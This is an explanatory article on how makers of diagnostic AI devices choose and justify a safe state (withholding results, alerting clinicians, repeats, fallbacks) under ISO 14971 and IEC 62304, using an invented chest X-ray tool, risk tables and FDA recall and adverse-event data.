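# Choosing a safe state for diagnostic AI: withholding results and alerting clinicians under ISO 14971 and IEC 62304

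## Diagnostic AI, the two standards and the idea of a safe state

Diagnostic AI is software that uses a trained model to read medical data, such as a scan, a heart trace or a tissue slide, and gives a clinician a finding. Software that its maker intends for diagnosis counts as a medical device, and the maker has to show that its risks are acceptable. Much of that work follows two international standards. ISO 14971 covers risk management, and IEC 62304 covers software development and maintenance.

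Suppose a patient comes to an emergency department with chest pain, and the software checks the chest X-ray for a collapsed lung. The model's score is close to 0 or 1 on most X-rays, but on this one it is 0.55, which leaves the finding uncertain. The software can show its best guess, withhold the result, or withhold the result and hand the case to a named person or queue with an alert and a reason. Withholding a result means not displaying a finding that the model has computed or could compute. If the software shows a wrong guess, staff may send the patient home with a collapsed lung. If it only withholds the result, the patient may be left waiting, or staff may take the blank screen to mean that the X-ray is normal. A handover takes up staff time, which in a busy department leaves less time for other patients.

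A device's safe state is the condition it enters when a fault or doubt arises. Calling that condition "safe" means judging its risk to be acceptable. This judgement is difficult for a diagnostic device, because the patient can still be in danger while the device is in its safe state.

### Managing risk under ISO 14971

ISO's *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019) is the third edition of ISO 14971. It applies to both software and hardware, and to every phase of a device's life from first concept to disposal. Sebelius, a member of the technical committee behind the 2019 edition, writes in *The illustrated guide to risk management for medical devices and ISO 14971* that risk management is a regulatory requirement in all major markets and that ISO 14971 is the go-to standard for it.

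The standard's vocabulary describes how a device comes to hurt someone. The table applies it to the X-ray.

| Term | Meaning | On the X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A potential source of harm | A wrong result, "no collapsed lung" |
| Sequence of events | The steps that lead to a hazardous situation | A skin fold hides the lung's edge, the model gives a low score, the screen shows "no collapsed lung" and the doctor believes it |
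| Hazardous situation | A circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard | The doctor plans care on the wrong result while the patient's lung is collapsed |
| Harm | Injury or damage to health, or damage to property or the environment | The patient's breathing fails |
| Risk | The probability of the harm combined with its severity | How often this happens, and how badly it ends |

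A wrong result does not always harm the patient. For example, a radiologist might tell the doctor that the result is wrong before it affects the patient's care. Designers can therefore prevent harm at several points between the error and the patient. IEC's *Medical device software* (2009), a technical report on applying ISO 14971 to software, treats finding these points as central to risk management, along with identifying the sequences of events that lead to a hazardous situation. The report also states that software is never itself a hazard but may contribute to hazardous situations, so the risk analysis has to cover the whole system around the code.

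ISO 14971 also uses "risk" more narrowly than general AI standards do, to cover only harm. Some of those standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which could include damage to a hospital's reputation or a missed sales target.

The process begins with a plan, in which the manufacturer sets its criteria for acceptable risk and the method and criteria for judging the device's overall remaining risk. In the risk analysis that follows, the team states the device's intended use and its reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning uses that the manufacturer did not intend but that ordinary human behaviour makes predictable. A likely example is a doctor taking an empty result field to mean that the image is normal. The team then identifies hazards and hazardous situations and estimates the probability and severity of harm. In risk evaluation, the team compares each estimate with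 the plan's criteria for acceptable risk.

When a risk needs reducing, the manufacturer chooses risk control measures, preferring inherently safe design, as BSI's *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971* explains. The manufacturer then evaluates the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once the measures are in place, and weighs it against the device's benefits where necessary. Before the device goes on sale, the manufacturer also evaluates the overall residual risk and carries out a review. After that, it keeps collecting information from production and use, and acts on anything relevant to safety.

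For a device that withholds results, the most important step in this process is checking for risks that arise from the risk control measures themselves, which ISO 14971 covers in a clause. IEC explains that a manufacturer must check that a measure it has put in place has not created new hazards or hazardous situations. Withholding a doubtful result is a risk control measure, so the delay, extra work and false reassurance it can cause belong in the same analysis as the wrong result it prevents.

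### What IEC 62304 governs

IEC's *Medical device software* (2015) is the current text of IEC 62304, which was published in 2006 and amended in 2015. It sets out processes for developing and maintaining medical software. Development covers planning, requirements, architecture, detailed design, coding, integration, system testing and release. Maintenance is as important as development because many incidents in the field result from servicing, including ill-judged updates and upgrades. Alongside development and maintenance, the manufacturer must manage software risks, control versions and changes, and handle reported problems. How rigorous these processes must be depends on the software's safety class. A second edition, which MathWorks' *IEC 62304* describes as expected, may change some details.

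IEC 62304 relies on ISO 14971 for risk management and adds a few requirements for software. According to its introduction, software can cause a hazardous situation indirectly, for example by giving misleading information that leads to the wrong treatment, and the manufacturer has to consider such cases. A diagnostic tool does not touch the patient or deliver energy or drugs, so nearly all the harm it can do is indirect.

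IEC 62304 does not cover validation or final release of the device, even when the device consists entirely of software. Suppose the X-ray tool has a gate, software that releases or withholds each result, and the gate is specified to withhold any result with a score between 0.3 and 0.7. Work under IEC 62304 can show that the gate does this on every film, including after an update, but clinical evidence is needed to show that 0.3 and 0.7 are the right thresholds or that patients fare better with the gate.

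### The 2026 guidance on machine learning

These processes suit trained models less well than they suit ordinary code. IEC divides the software events that contribute to hazardous situations into specification errors and coding errors. It advises teams to judge most of the resulting risks on severity alone, because nobody can accurately estimate the probability of an undiscovered bug. But a model may misread a blurred film even if its code contains no errors, and a team can measure how often the model is wrong, at least on films that resemble those in the test set.

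In June 2026 ISO published a supplement for such devices, ISO/TS 24971-2. ISO (2026) describes it as guidance on applying the ISO 14971 process to devices that use machine learning and on the risks specific to that technology. The introduction to the final draft, which ISO (2026) put to a vote between February and May, states that the document neither provides a new risk management process nor expands the requirements of ISO 14971. A manufacturer that already follows ISO 14971 keeps its process and considers additional questions within it.

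Some of the draft's advice applies directly to a device that withholds results. The manufacturer should set the device's acceptance criteria during concept development, before test results can influence them. The draft also keeps those criteria separate from the criteria for acceptable risk. A model might reach its target accuracy and still carry an unacceptable risk, for instance because its few errors fall on the sickest patients. The risk management team should include people who know the clinical workflow and the place where clinicians will use the device, because otherwise the team may not know who would review a withheld film overnight.

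The document does not apply to devices that use large language models or generative AI. A month after its publication, *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), from the testing and certification organisation NSF, called this exclusion "conceptually leaky". Large language models and generative models are machine learning models under the document's own definition, and many products mix the techniques. NSF's examples include a classifier built on a foundation model (a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to narrower tasks), an image-cleaning step that uses a generative network, and a language model that can output only a few fixed labels. Manufacturers of such devices will have to decide for themselves whether the document applies and justify that decision in their risk files.

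A document can define a broad class and then exclude part of it, so NSF goes too far in calling the exclusion self-contradictory on a strict reading. The practical complaint is stronger, since two X-ray tools could show doctors the same two labels and carry the same clinical risks, yet the guidance would cover one and arguably not the other because their developers built the models differently. The second tool's manufacturer must still follow the ISO 14971 process, and it can use the supplement's questions where they fit.

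NSF's second criticism matters more for the design of a gate. The supplement names hazards in useful detail, with a 15-row table that covers overtrust and diagnostic information among other subjects, but it rarely gives acceptable limits or ways to measure them, so manufacturers will have to find their numbers elsewhere. It mentions thresholds for detecting drift, a gradual change in the data or in the model's performance, but doesn't develop them. NSF concedes that this lack of specifics may suit a document of its kind.

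### Where the safe state comes from

The idea of a safe state belongs to functional safety, the branch of engineering concerned with control and protection systems that must work correctly to keep people from harm. Its main generic standard is IEC 61508. That standard does not cover medical devices, and *Functional safety*, by the consultancy Johner Institute, points out that the relevant medical standards and laws do not define the term "functional safety". Ideas from functional safety still reached the medical field because IEC 61508 served as a basis for IEC 62304.

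In functional safety, a safe state is one of several responses to a fault. A system with two channels that monitor each other can switch from the failed channel to the healthy one, use the other channel's sensor, take a majority vote if it has several sensors, sound an alarm, or put the device into a safe state. The Johner Institute also says designers should assume that a fault the system can recognise is safe if the system can be taken out of operation, which explains why stopping is so attractive. An industrial press meets this condition because it cannot crush anyone once it stops. A heart-lung machine does not, because its pump must not fail while the patient depends on it.

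Even where stopping is possible, the manufacturer has to weigh availability against safety. The Johner Institute gives the example of an infusion pump with two sensors for air in the tube, where one detects air and the other does not. A pump that stops at every such disagreement will stop more often, and the interruptions can raise the risk to the patient.

Driverless cars show the same trade-off. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, write that a vehicle in a situation beyond its limits commonly pulls over to a safe place or, in favourable conditions, stops in its lane. In San Francisco, robotaxis that immobilised themselves to avoid a crash got in the way of emergency crews. The city's emergency responders reported at least 55 incidents of robotaxi interference of various kinds, and the fire department's count later rose to 74. None definitively led to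 injury, but the incidents delayed crews and distracted them from the emergency. Many robotaxis have also stranded themselves at once, in one case reportedly because a concert had overloaded the mobile phone network. A stationary car is safe if collision is the only hazard considered, but that leaves out the hazard of blocking a fire engine.

Koopman and Widen also describe a distinction from the car industry that suits diagnostic AI better than the classic picture of a broken part. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, while ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the specification is incomplete or the technology has reached its limits. A score of 0.55 on a blurred film is a hazard of the second kind. A switch can detect an open guard on a press, but a model may fail to detect that an input is unlike its training data.

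The Fraunhofer *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a general catalogue for assessing AI, distinguishes two responses to an error. Under fault tolerance, the system maintains its basic functions until someone corrects the error. In a fail-safe state, which the catalogue describes as "safe but dysfunctional", the system gives up those functions. An automated car illustrates both. If its object detection becomes too uncertain about an obstacle's position, the car may briefly ignore that reading, provided the last known distance is large for its speed. Otherwise it should brake at once. The right response depends on how much time the situation allows, for a patient as well as for a car.

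### Why a diagnostic device has no ready-made safe state

Neither ISO 14971 nor IEC 62304 specifies a safe state for diagnostic devices. Such a requirement would fit poorly with ISO 14971, which requires manufacturers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. ISO 14971 also does not cover decisions to use a device in a particular clinical procedure, some of which only a qualified practitioner who knows the patient can make. IEC's 2009 guidance comes closest to offering a set of options, listing ways to handle failure conditions: warn the user in time for an informed intervention, offer reduced functions, shut down safely when possible, and recover quickly. The guidance does not rank these options or add requirements to either standard.

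So the manufacturer has to choose a safe state and justify it through the risk management process. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, which covers AI of all kinds, gives a usable outline for the argument. For each fail-safe strategy, the developer should record what triggers it, how quickly it must act, what state it should reach, how reliably it gets there, and how much damage is tolerable on the way. If the strategy could itself cause damage, the developer must show that they considered alternatives and chose the least damaging one. If the strategy hands control to a user, that user must be told beforehand and given instructions.

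That last condition matters most in diagnosis. Stopping a press removes the danger because the press caused it, but a collapsed lung stays in the patient's chest whatever the software does. Withholding a result prevents harm from wrong information, but the disease still runs its course. What happens to the patient then depends on the fallback, which is whatever care follows once the device has withheld its result, such as an ordinary reading by a clinician or a repeat image. A claim that a diagnostic device has a safe state is therefore a claim about the hospital as well as the software, and a manufacturer cannot support it by examining only its own software.

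If a hospital can still work the way it did before it bought the tool, withholding a result leaves nobody worse off. It can no longer work that way once the department has cut its night-time radiology cover, or once its doctors have got into the habit of looking at the screen before the film.

*KinyaMed* (2026) reports a version of this problem in a triage system for speakers of Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda. An early build fell back on keyword matching whenever no trained model was available. On test cases, the matcher caught a small minority of the critical patients and sent most of the other critical patients to the routine queue with a confident message. The developers report only the direction of this result because they did not keep the script that produced the exact rates. They judged the matcher worse than having no classifier, reasoning that nobody triages a patient whom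 the system has already triaged. In the current build, if the model is missing, cannot classify the case or takes too long, staff get an error with an instruction to triage by hand, and the system writes no urgency level or queue entry that anyone could mistake for a decision.

*KinyaMed* presents this only as an argument from design. No model has yet passed the project's own tests, and there are no results from using the refusal with patients. The reasoning still applies to the X-ray. A refusal is useful if it leaves the task visibly undone, so that a person does it. This depends on somebody being free to do it.

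### A chest X-ray tool

An invented example illustrates these choices. A hospital's emergency department uses a tool that reads 10,000 chest X-rays a year, or about 27 a day, for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung in which air has escaped into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Of those X-rays, 200 (2%) show a pneumothorax, which is roughly one every two days.

The tool scores each film and converts the score into one of two results, "pneumothorax" or "no pneumothorax". The emergency doctor sees the result within minutes and acts on it by treating the patient, ordering more tests or sending the patient home. A radiologist reads the same film hours later and writes the formal report. The radiologist will catch many of the tool's errors, but only after the doctor has acted and some patients have left the hospital.

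A tool that answered "no pneumothorax" to every film would be right 98% of the time but would miss all 200 patients with the condition, so overall accuracy is a poor guide to its safety. A tool that withheld every result would never show a wrong one, but it would be useless, and the 200 patients would depend entirely on what the emergency doctor could see in the film until the radiologist's report arrived. Every practical design withholds the results for some films and releases the rest, and somebody needs to read each film with a withheld result before the radiologist would normally have reached it.

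## Analysing the harm from wrong, missing and late results

The risk analysis has to cover late and missing results as well as wrong ones. In *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, van Vroonhoven, who convenes the international working group on risk management for medical devices, explains that the analysis starts with the device's intended use and that a clear description of that use also defines what counts as misuse.

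### Who acts on the result, and how soon

A statement of intended use covers the disease and part of the body, the patients, the users and their surroundings, and how the device reaches its diagnosis. A team deciding whether to withhold results also needs to know who acts on a result, how soon, and who else will review the case. With the X-ray tool, nobody is due to check the film between the emergency doctor's decision and the radiologist's report, so a wrong or missing result can go uncorrected for hours.

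The risks would be different if the tool only set priorities. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a separate category for such products, called triage and notification software. According to its *TPLC* database of device types, this software picks out urgent images for named users to review and gives them no other information from its analysis. If it misses a collapsed lung, the film keeps its usual place in the radiologist's queue, and the emergency doctor does not see the words "no pneumothorax".

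Users do not always respect that limit. FDA's letter *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* warns that health care providers may not realise that this software, which looks for blocked arteries in the brain, is for triage only. Relying on it for diagnosis could lead to a delayed or missed diagnosis. A manufacturer of similar software could now hardly argue that such misuse is unforeseeable.

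Misuse can also be unintentional. Van Vroonhoven quotes the definition of "use error" from the usability standard IEC 62366-1, which includes a lack of action as well as an action. A doctor makes a use error by overlooking a notice or by taking an empty result field to mean a normal film. The manufacturer has to consider such errors if they are predictable, even if the instructions explain what an empty field means.

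### Five failures of the X-ray tool

The table below covers five failures of an invented tool. The severity levels (minor, major, critical and fatal) follow an example in van Vroonhoven's paper, but manufacturers choose and define their own. Here, minor means a passing injury, major means lasting damage or an injury that needs treatment, and critical means a threat to life. The severity given for each failure is an assumption. A real team would base it on published evidence and the judgement of emergency doctors.

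| Failure | Cause | Sequence of events | Hazardous situation | Harm | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident miss | A skin fold hides the lung's edge, and the model gives a low score | The screen shows "no pneumothorax" and the doctor believes it | The doctor plans care on a wrong result while the patient's lung is collapsed | The collapse worsens and the patient's breathing fails | Critical, possibly fatal |
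| False alarm | The model mistakes a skin fold for the lung's edge | The screen shows "pneumothorax" and the doctor decides to drain the air | The doctor starts to treat a healthy lung | The drain causes bleeding or an infection | Major |
| Withheld result that the doctor notices | The film is blurred, and the gate withholds the result | The doctor sees the notice and finds someone to read the film | A patient with a collapsed lung waits for a reader | Pain and breathlessness last longer | Minor |
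| Withheld result that nobody notices | The film is blurred, and the notice appears on a screen that nobody is watching | The doctor assumes that the tool is still working and sees other patients | A patient with a collapsed lung waits for hours, and nobody knows that the film needs a reader | The collapse worsens and the patient's breathing fails | Critical |
| Withheld result that the doctor reads as "normal" | The film is blurred, and the empty field looks like a negative result | The doctor concludes that there is no pneumothorax | The patient goes home with an untreated collapsed lung | The collapse worsens far from help | Critical, possibly fatal |

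One hazardous situation can lead to several kinds of harm, and van Vroonhoven advises teams to assess each as a separate risk. Recording only the worst case would hide milder harms that happen far more often. For example, when a doctor notices that a result was withheld, the risk table needs another row for harm to the department's other patients, because dealing with the film takes someone away from other work. If the gate withholds 1,000 films a year, this happens about three times a day.

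ISO 14971 defines harm as injury or damage, so a delay is not itself a harm. The harm is whatever the disease does to the patient during the delay, so the team has to know how long the delay lasts. A doctor who notices the missing result might find someone to read the image in ten minutes. If nobody notices, the patient may wait for the radiologist's report. The gate withholds the result in both cases, and the difference in severity comes entirely from whether staff know it is missing.

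False reassurance can do more harm than delay because it also removes the checks that would have ended the delay. Doctors have a reason to look at the film if they know there is no result, but not if they believe the film is normal. The patient may then ignore worsening breathlessness because the hospital found nothing wrong. If a doctor takes a blank field to mean a normal result, the patient can be sent home untreated, just as after a confident false negative, even though the software never showed a wrong answer.

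### Estimating the probability of harm

Risk combines severity with the probability of harm, P. Van Vroonhoven describes a way of splitting that probability in two. P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation arises, and P2 is the probability that the situation then leads to harm:

P = P1 × P2

Splitting the probability of harm into P1 and P2 is optional. *Probability of Occurrence* (Randall, 2023) reproduces a forum message in which Edwin Bills writes that the split began as a teaching tool in the standard's annexes, to explain why the probability of a failure differs from the probability of harm. It suits diagnostic tools because different people can estimate the two parts. Engineers can estimate P1 by measuring how often the model is wrong and testing how doctors act on what the screen shows. Clinicians have to judge P2, because it depends on the disease and on how quickly someone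 corrects the mistake.

Test results for BriefCase, an FDA-cleared triage tool that flags suspected pneumothorax on chest X-rays, provide a starting point for analysing the confident miss. RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI*, a guide to US regulation from a society of regulatory professionals, reports that BriefCase flagged 94.2% of the 139 films that showed a pneumothorax and wrongly flagged 9.2% of the 480 that did not.

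Suppose the invented tool performs as well as BriefCase and has no gate. If it processes 200 cases of collapsed lung in a year, it would miss 5.8% of them, or about 12. Suppose the doctor spots half of these on the film, and one in ten of the remaining patients is seriously harmed before the radiologist's report corrects the error.

A doctor may read a withheld result as "normal". Suppose the tool's gate withholds 1,000 results a year, and 40 of those films show a pneumothorax. Suppose also that the doctor takes 5% of those 40 empty fields to mean a normal film and sends the patients home. P2 stays at one in ten, because these patients are in the same position as those with a confident miss.

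| | Confident miss, without a gate | Withheld result read as "normal" |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lungs that the tool misses or withholds each year | 12 | 40 |
| Share that the doctor also fails to catch | 50% | 5% |
| Hazardous situations a year | 6 | 2 |
| P1, per film | 0.0006 | 0.0002 |
| P2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| P, per film | 0.00006 | 0.00002 |
| Serious harm | About once in 20 months | About once in 5 years |

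The estimate that the gate cuts the risk by two thirds assumes that it catches every miss. Suppose it catches only half of them. Then the tool would have missed 6 of the 40 collapsed lungs among the withheld films and got the other 34 right. The doctor would have spotted 3 of those 6 misses even without the gate, so the gate prevents 3 hazardous situations a year. It also creates 2, because the doctor misreads 5% of the 40 empty fields. If that rate were 7.5%, the gate would create as many hazardous situations as it prevented, even before the team counted any harm from delay. Experiments on overreliance can help a team choose a realistic figure.

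Van Vroonhoven advises against estimating a device's risk as if a control measure that is always part of its design were absent. This saves work once a team has decided to include a gate, but a team still deciding needs to estimate the risk both with and without it.

Such estimates rest on little data. BriefCase's test included only 139 films with a pneumothorax, so the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is 89.9% to 97.8%. For the invented tool, that interval corresponds to about 4 to 20 misses a year. The detection rate on films from another hospital could fall outside this interval.

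There is even less evidence for P2. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) looked for trials and publications on every AI device the FDA had cleared by December 5, 2025, and found that researchers had evaluated only three of the 1,357 on outcomes such as death, illness or hospital readmission. A manufacturer will usually have to estimate P2 from clinicians' judgement and what doctors know about the untreated disease.

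A risk analysis should therefore record the assumptions behind each number. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about risk analyses drafted with large language models. Its review of 90 papers found that the models quickly produce useful candidate entries but miss rare hazards and propose weak control measures. The paper calls for experts to review every severity and probability score, because a score without recorded assumptions may mislead reviewers. A score that a person has guessed may mislead them in the same way.

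### Why software bugs need a different approach

A team can count a model's mistakes on test films, but not the bugs it hasn't found. Suppose an undiscovered bug leaves the result field empty whenever a patient's name contains an accented letter. IEC points out that software does not fail randomly from wear, as a mechanical part can. This bug occurs for every such name and no others, so its frequency depends on how common those names are among the hospital's patients.

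Many manufacturers deal with unknown bugs by assuming that the software will fail. In *Software Risk Management & probability of occurrence as per IEC 62304*, a practitioner forum discussion, one contributor describes setting the probability of failure to 1. In practice, this means giving it the highest level on the company's risk chart, such as "frequent". The team then focuses on how severe the harm could be and how to prevent it.

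The assumption that software defects are 100% probable causes trouble if a team applies it throughout the analysis. The Johner Institute quotes Georg Heidenreich, who followed the discussions in the standards working group, as saying that the 100% figure is only for choosing a software safety class under IEC 62304, not for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The institute objects to the wider use because the risk from standalone software would then rarely be acceptable.

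A team can avoid this problem by applying the figure only to the bug. In the Johner Institute's example, software displays the wrong medication. That becomes a hazardous situation only if nobody detects the error before the patient takes the drug. For the X-ray tool, the team can assume that a bug will empty the result field and then estimate how often a doctor would fail to notice. P1 is then less than 1, and its uncertainty comes from human behaviour, which the team can test with real users.

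### How severity changes with the setting

Gangopadhyay and colleagues observe that the same technical failure can have different consequences for safety depending on the intended use and the patient. The next table compares the X-ray tool with two other invented tools, one that checks eye photographs in a yearly screening programme and one that assesses pictures of slow-growing skin lesions. The timings and severities are again assumptions.

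| | Collapsed lung | Yearly eye screening | Slow-growing skin lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay that begins to matter | Minutes to hours | Months | Weeks to months |
| Next planned look at the case | The radiologist's report, hours later | Next year's screening | None, unless the patient comes back |
| Withheld result, noticed | Minor | Minor | Minor |
| Withheld result, unnoticed | Critical | Major, if the patient loses some sight | Major, if the lesion needs more surgery |
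| Withheld result read as "normal" | Critical, possibly fatal | Major, if the patient loses some sight | Critical, possibly fatal, if the lesion is a cancer |

Withholding a result is much safer when the disease progresses slowly and staff notice that the result is missing. The screening programme can take another photograph next week, and the skin patient can wait for a dermatologist. A designer could let these tools withhold results more often than the X-ray tool, provided the clinics can handle the extra appointments.

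Slow progression is much less of an advantage if nobody notices the error. A patient with a collapsed lung is in the emergency department and may be visibly short of breath, so a nurse may realise that something is wrong. The screening patient has gone home feeling well, so a lost result may go unnoticed until the next appointment. If the clinic reports that the skin patient's lesion is harmless, there may be no next appointment, and the patient may not return until the lesion has visibly changed. The team therefore has to consider when the next check will happen as well as how fast the disease progresses.

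### Reported harm and recalls

Recalls provide the broadest evidence that AI devices fail in these ways. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) compared 950 FDA-cleared devices with the agency's recall records and found 182 recalls involving 60 of them. Manufacturers attributed 109 of the recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 to delayed or lost function. The first group covered about 935,000 units and the second about 756,000. Lost function is a broader category than missing results, and a recall does not mean that a patient was harmed. Still, recalls for delayed or lost function were common enough that a risk analysis covering only wrong results would be incomplete.

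The link between recalls and use errors is less certain. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) found that manufacturers had recalled 43 of 903 devices, after a median of 458 days on the market. Incorrect use was associated with an estimated 3.3-fold higher rate of recall, but the 95% credible interval ran from 0.97 to 10.71, so the data are compatible with anything from no difference to a roughly tenfold higher rate.

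Several recent cases of missing information involve ordinary software that carries results to clinicians. The FDA's records do not describe these products as AI:

- In April 2025 Philips wrote to customers about a fault in its cardiology software that, according to the FDA, could leave information missing or incomplete in a patient's report.
- In August 2025 Change Healthcare began the recall listed in FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Change Healthcare Radiology Solutions Software* (2025). The reason, given in AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0030-2026* (2025), was that radiology reports might not display in full.
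- In May 2026 GE Healthcare told customers that its imaging server might open the previous patient's exam instead of the one the user had chosen. The FDA notes that the software gives no warning when this happens.

These faults matter to a diagnostic AI because its results may pass through similar software. A reporting system that cuts off text could remove the notice that a result is missing and leave a blank space. The doctor might then take the film to be normal, even though the AI tool had worked correctly.

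Alerts from AI devices have also failed to arrive. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, studied 943 adverse event reports that the FDA received between 2010 and 2023. Two concerned the WAVE Clinical Platform, which lets staff monitor patients' heart traces and alarms remotely. In both cases, the system did not send emergency alerts to the intended recipients. Neither incident led to severe harm, but Babic and colleagues note that a recurrence could cause serious injury or death.

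Another report in the same collection illustrates false reassurance. In January 2019 a patient received a negative result from a HeartFlow analysis, a test for heart disease. The patient later developed serious chest pain, a CT scan showed that the result had been wrong, and doctors arranged an urgent cardiac catheterisation. HeartFlow investigated and concluded that an analyst's mistake, not the software, was the cause. The cause affects what needs fixing, but it did not change the danger to the patient.

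Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) describes the TruDi system, which shows sinus surgeons where their instruments are. In the roughly three years before the system gained AI, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Since then, the FDA has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least 10 people were reportedly injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Such reports cannot establish cause, and the system's current owner says there is no credible evidence that the AI caused any injury. TruDi is also a surgical tool, and resembles the X-ray tool only in that doctors act on its information straight away.

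Medtronic's LINQ heart monitors are a closer match. Novyny.LIVE's *AI in medicine is harming people*, a summary of the Reuters investigation, says that Medtronic reviewed 16 reports of missed heart rhythm problems and concluded that the device had missed only one. None of the cases involved harm to a patient. The company attributed some of the reports to data display errors or user confusion. The algorithm may not have been at fault in those cases, but a clinician cannot act on an abnormal rhythm they never see.

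### What incident databases miss

Incident databases are poor at capturing a result that never appeared, because somebody first has to realise that it was due. Babic and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a triage tool that doctors find useless and ignore. The doctors have no reason to report it, so neither the manufacturer nor the regulator learns of the problem. A busy emergency department could overlook a missing X-ray result just as easily.

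Reporting rules can also miss harm from withheld results. In the US, manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries linked to their devices, and any malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. A gate that withholds a doubtful result is working as designed, so it has not malfunctioned. If a patient then deteriorates while waiting for someone to read the film, staff may blame the delay on a busy night and never connect the injury with the tool.

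Even reports that reach the database often lack the details that would explain what happened. None of the 943 reports that Babic and colleagues studied gave the location of the event, and 32% gave no date. In 73% of the 943, it was unclear whether the reporter was a health professional. Location matters particularly for a missing result, because the delay depends on who was available to read the film.

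Relevant reports are also hard to find. The event-type field in the FDA's database records only whether an event was a malfunction, an injury or a death. Both WAVE reports appear there as malfunctions, and the missing alerts appear in the users' descriptions. The FDA also has more specific problem codes. Ren and colleagues combined these with an international set of codes to sort reports into 27 broad types of problem, with a single category for software.

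The number of reports is a poor measure of risk. Fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports that Babic and colleagues examined, possibly because their manufacturers are unusually diligent about reporting. The database also does not record how often clinicians use each device, so nobody can turn the counts into rates.

A team can still use these databases to find sequences of events that belong in its hazard table. It should not use them to estimate P1, or treat an absence of reports as evidence that results rarely go missing. To estimate P1 and measure how often results go missing, the manufacturer and the hospital need to do their own count by matching each film that enters the tool with a result or a notice that reached a clinician. Any film with neither is a missing result, even if nobody reported it.

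## Choosing what the device does when confidence drops

After analysing the harms, the team has to decide what the device will do when a result looks doubtful. The team has six main options and can combine them. For example, the X-ray tool could request a new image when a film is blurred and alert a clinician when the film is sharp but the model is unsure.

### Six behaviours

The simplest option is to show the result with a warning, such as "no pneumothorax, low confidence". Nobody has to wait, and the doctor loses no information. A manufacturer can defend this when the person who sees the warning has the skill and time to judge the film without the tool. A radiologist usually does, but a junior doctor in a crowded emergency department may not, and will still see the words "no pneumothorax" on the screen.

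If the device withholds the result and alerts a clinician, those words never appear. Withholding the result is defensible if somebody competent can read the film before the patient's condition worsens and would do better on such films than the model.

Withholding silently means showing neither a result nor a notice. The X-ray tool's manufacturer could not defend this, because the doctor expects a result for every film. Silence is easier to defend in a triage product that flags only a few urgent films. Even then, each unflagged film must go to the same reader, at the same place in the queue, as it would without the tool. The manufacturer also has to log the films that the model could not assess, because users cannot tell them from films that it cleared.

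When confidence is low because the image is poor, for example because the patient moved or the top of the lung is outside the frame, the software can request a repeat. This works best while the patient is still in the X-ray room. A repeat takes a few minutes and adds a small dose of radiation, and a very sick patient may not manage a second film. It won't help if the doubt comes from the patient's anatomy. Some people with emphysema have large air pockets that resemble a collapsed lung, and these will look just as confusing on the next film. These patients need a different test, such as ultrasound or a CT scan, or an experienced reader. The software therefore has to distinguish a poor image from a difficult case, and it should limit the number of repeats.

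The device can also switch to a simpler method. *A Dempster-Shafer approach to trustworthy AI* (Fidon, Aertsen and colleagues, 2022) describes such a switch for software that labels the tissue at every voxel, or three-dimensional pixel, in MRI scans of fetal brains. The system runs both a neural network and a method that aligns reference scans with the new one. The network is usually precise but can fail badly on unusual brains or on scans from unfamiliar hospitals. The alignment method may be less precise, but it copes better with unfamiliar scans. Anatomical rules, such as that a certain region cannot contain white matter, determine which method prevails at each voxel.

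The system first mixes the two methods' probabilities, giving the fallback method a weight ε, which can be very small:

p = (1 − ε) × p(network) + ε × p(fallback)

It then applies the rules. Completely excluding a tissue means deleting it and rescaling the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose ε is 0.01, the network is certain that a voxel is white matter, and the fallback method gives 70% cerebellum and 30% fluid. The mixture is 99% white matter, 0.7% cerebellum and 0.3% fluid. If the rules exclude white matter, the rest rescales to 70% cerebellum and 30% fluid, which is the fallback's answer. If the rules allow white matter, the network's answer is almost unchanged.

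This made four networks more robust on a dataset of 540 scans from 13 centres. But the switch detects only errors that break a rule, so it would miss a false "no pneumothorax", which is anatomically possible for any chest X-ray. A skin fold that misleads the main model may also mislead a simpler one. The Kinyarwanda triage system also used a simpler method, a keyword matcher, which its developers judged worse than having no classifier. Switching is defensible only if the manufacturer has tested the simpler method on cases where the main model fails and the screen shows which method produced the result.

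Taking the whole device out of use makes sense when the doubt is about the device rather than a single film. An update may have gone wrong, the hospital may have installed an X-ray machine whose images the model has never processed, or the share of withheld films may have jumped overnight from 10% to 40%. The gate itself may then be unreliable, so it is unwise to keep using it to screen individual films. During a week without the tool, emergency doctors have to read about 190 films on their own, around four of them showing a collapsed lung, until the radiologist's reports arrive.

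### ISO 14971's order of preference

ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to consider risk control measures in a fixed order. Inherently safe design comes first, because it removes a hazard or prevents the hazardous situation from arising. Protective measures come second, and these leave the hazard in place but guard against it. Information for safety, such as warnings and instructions, comes last, along with training where appropriate, because it works only if people notice and act on it. Manufacturers can combine measures from all three levels.

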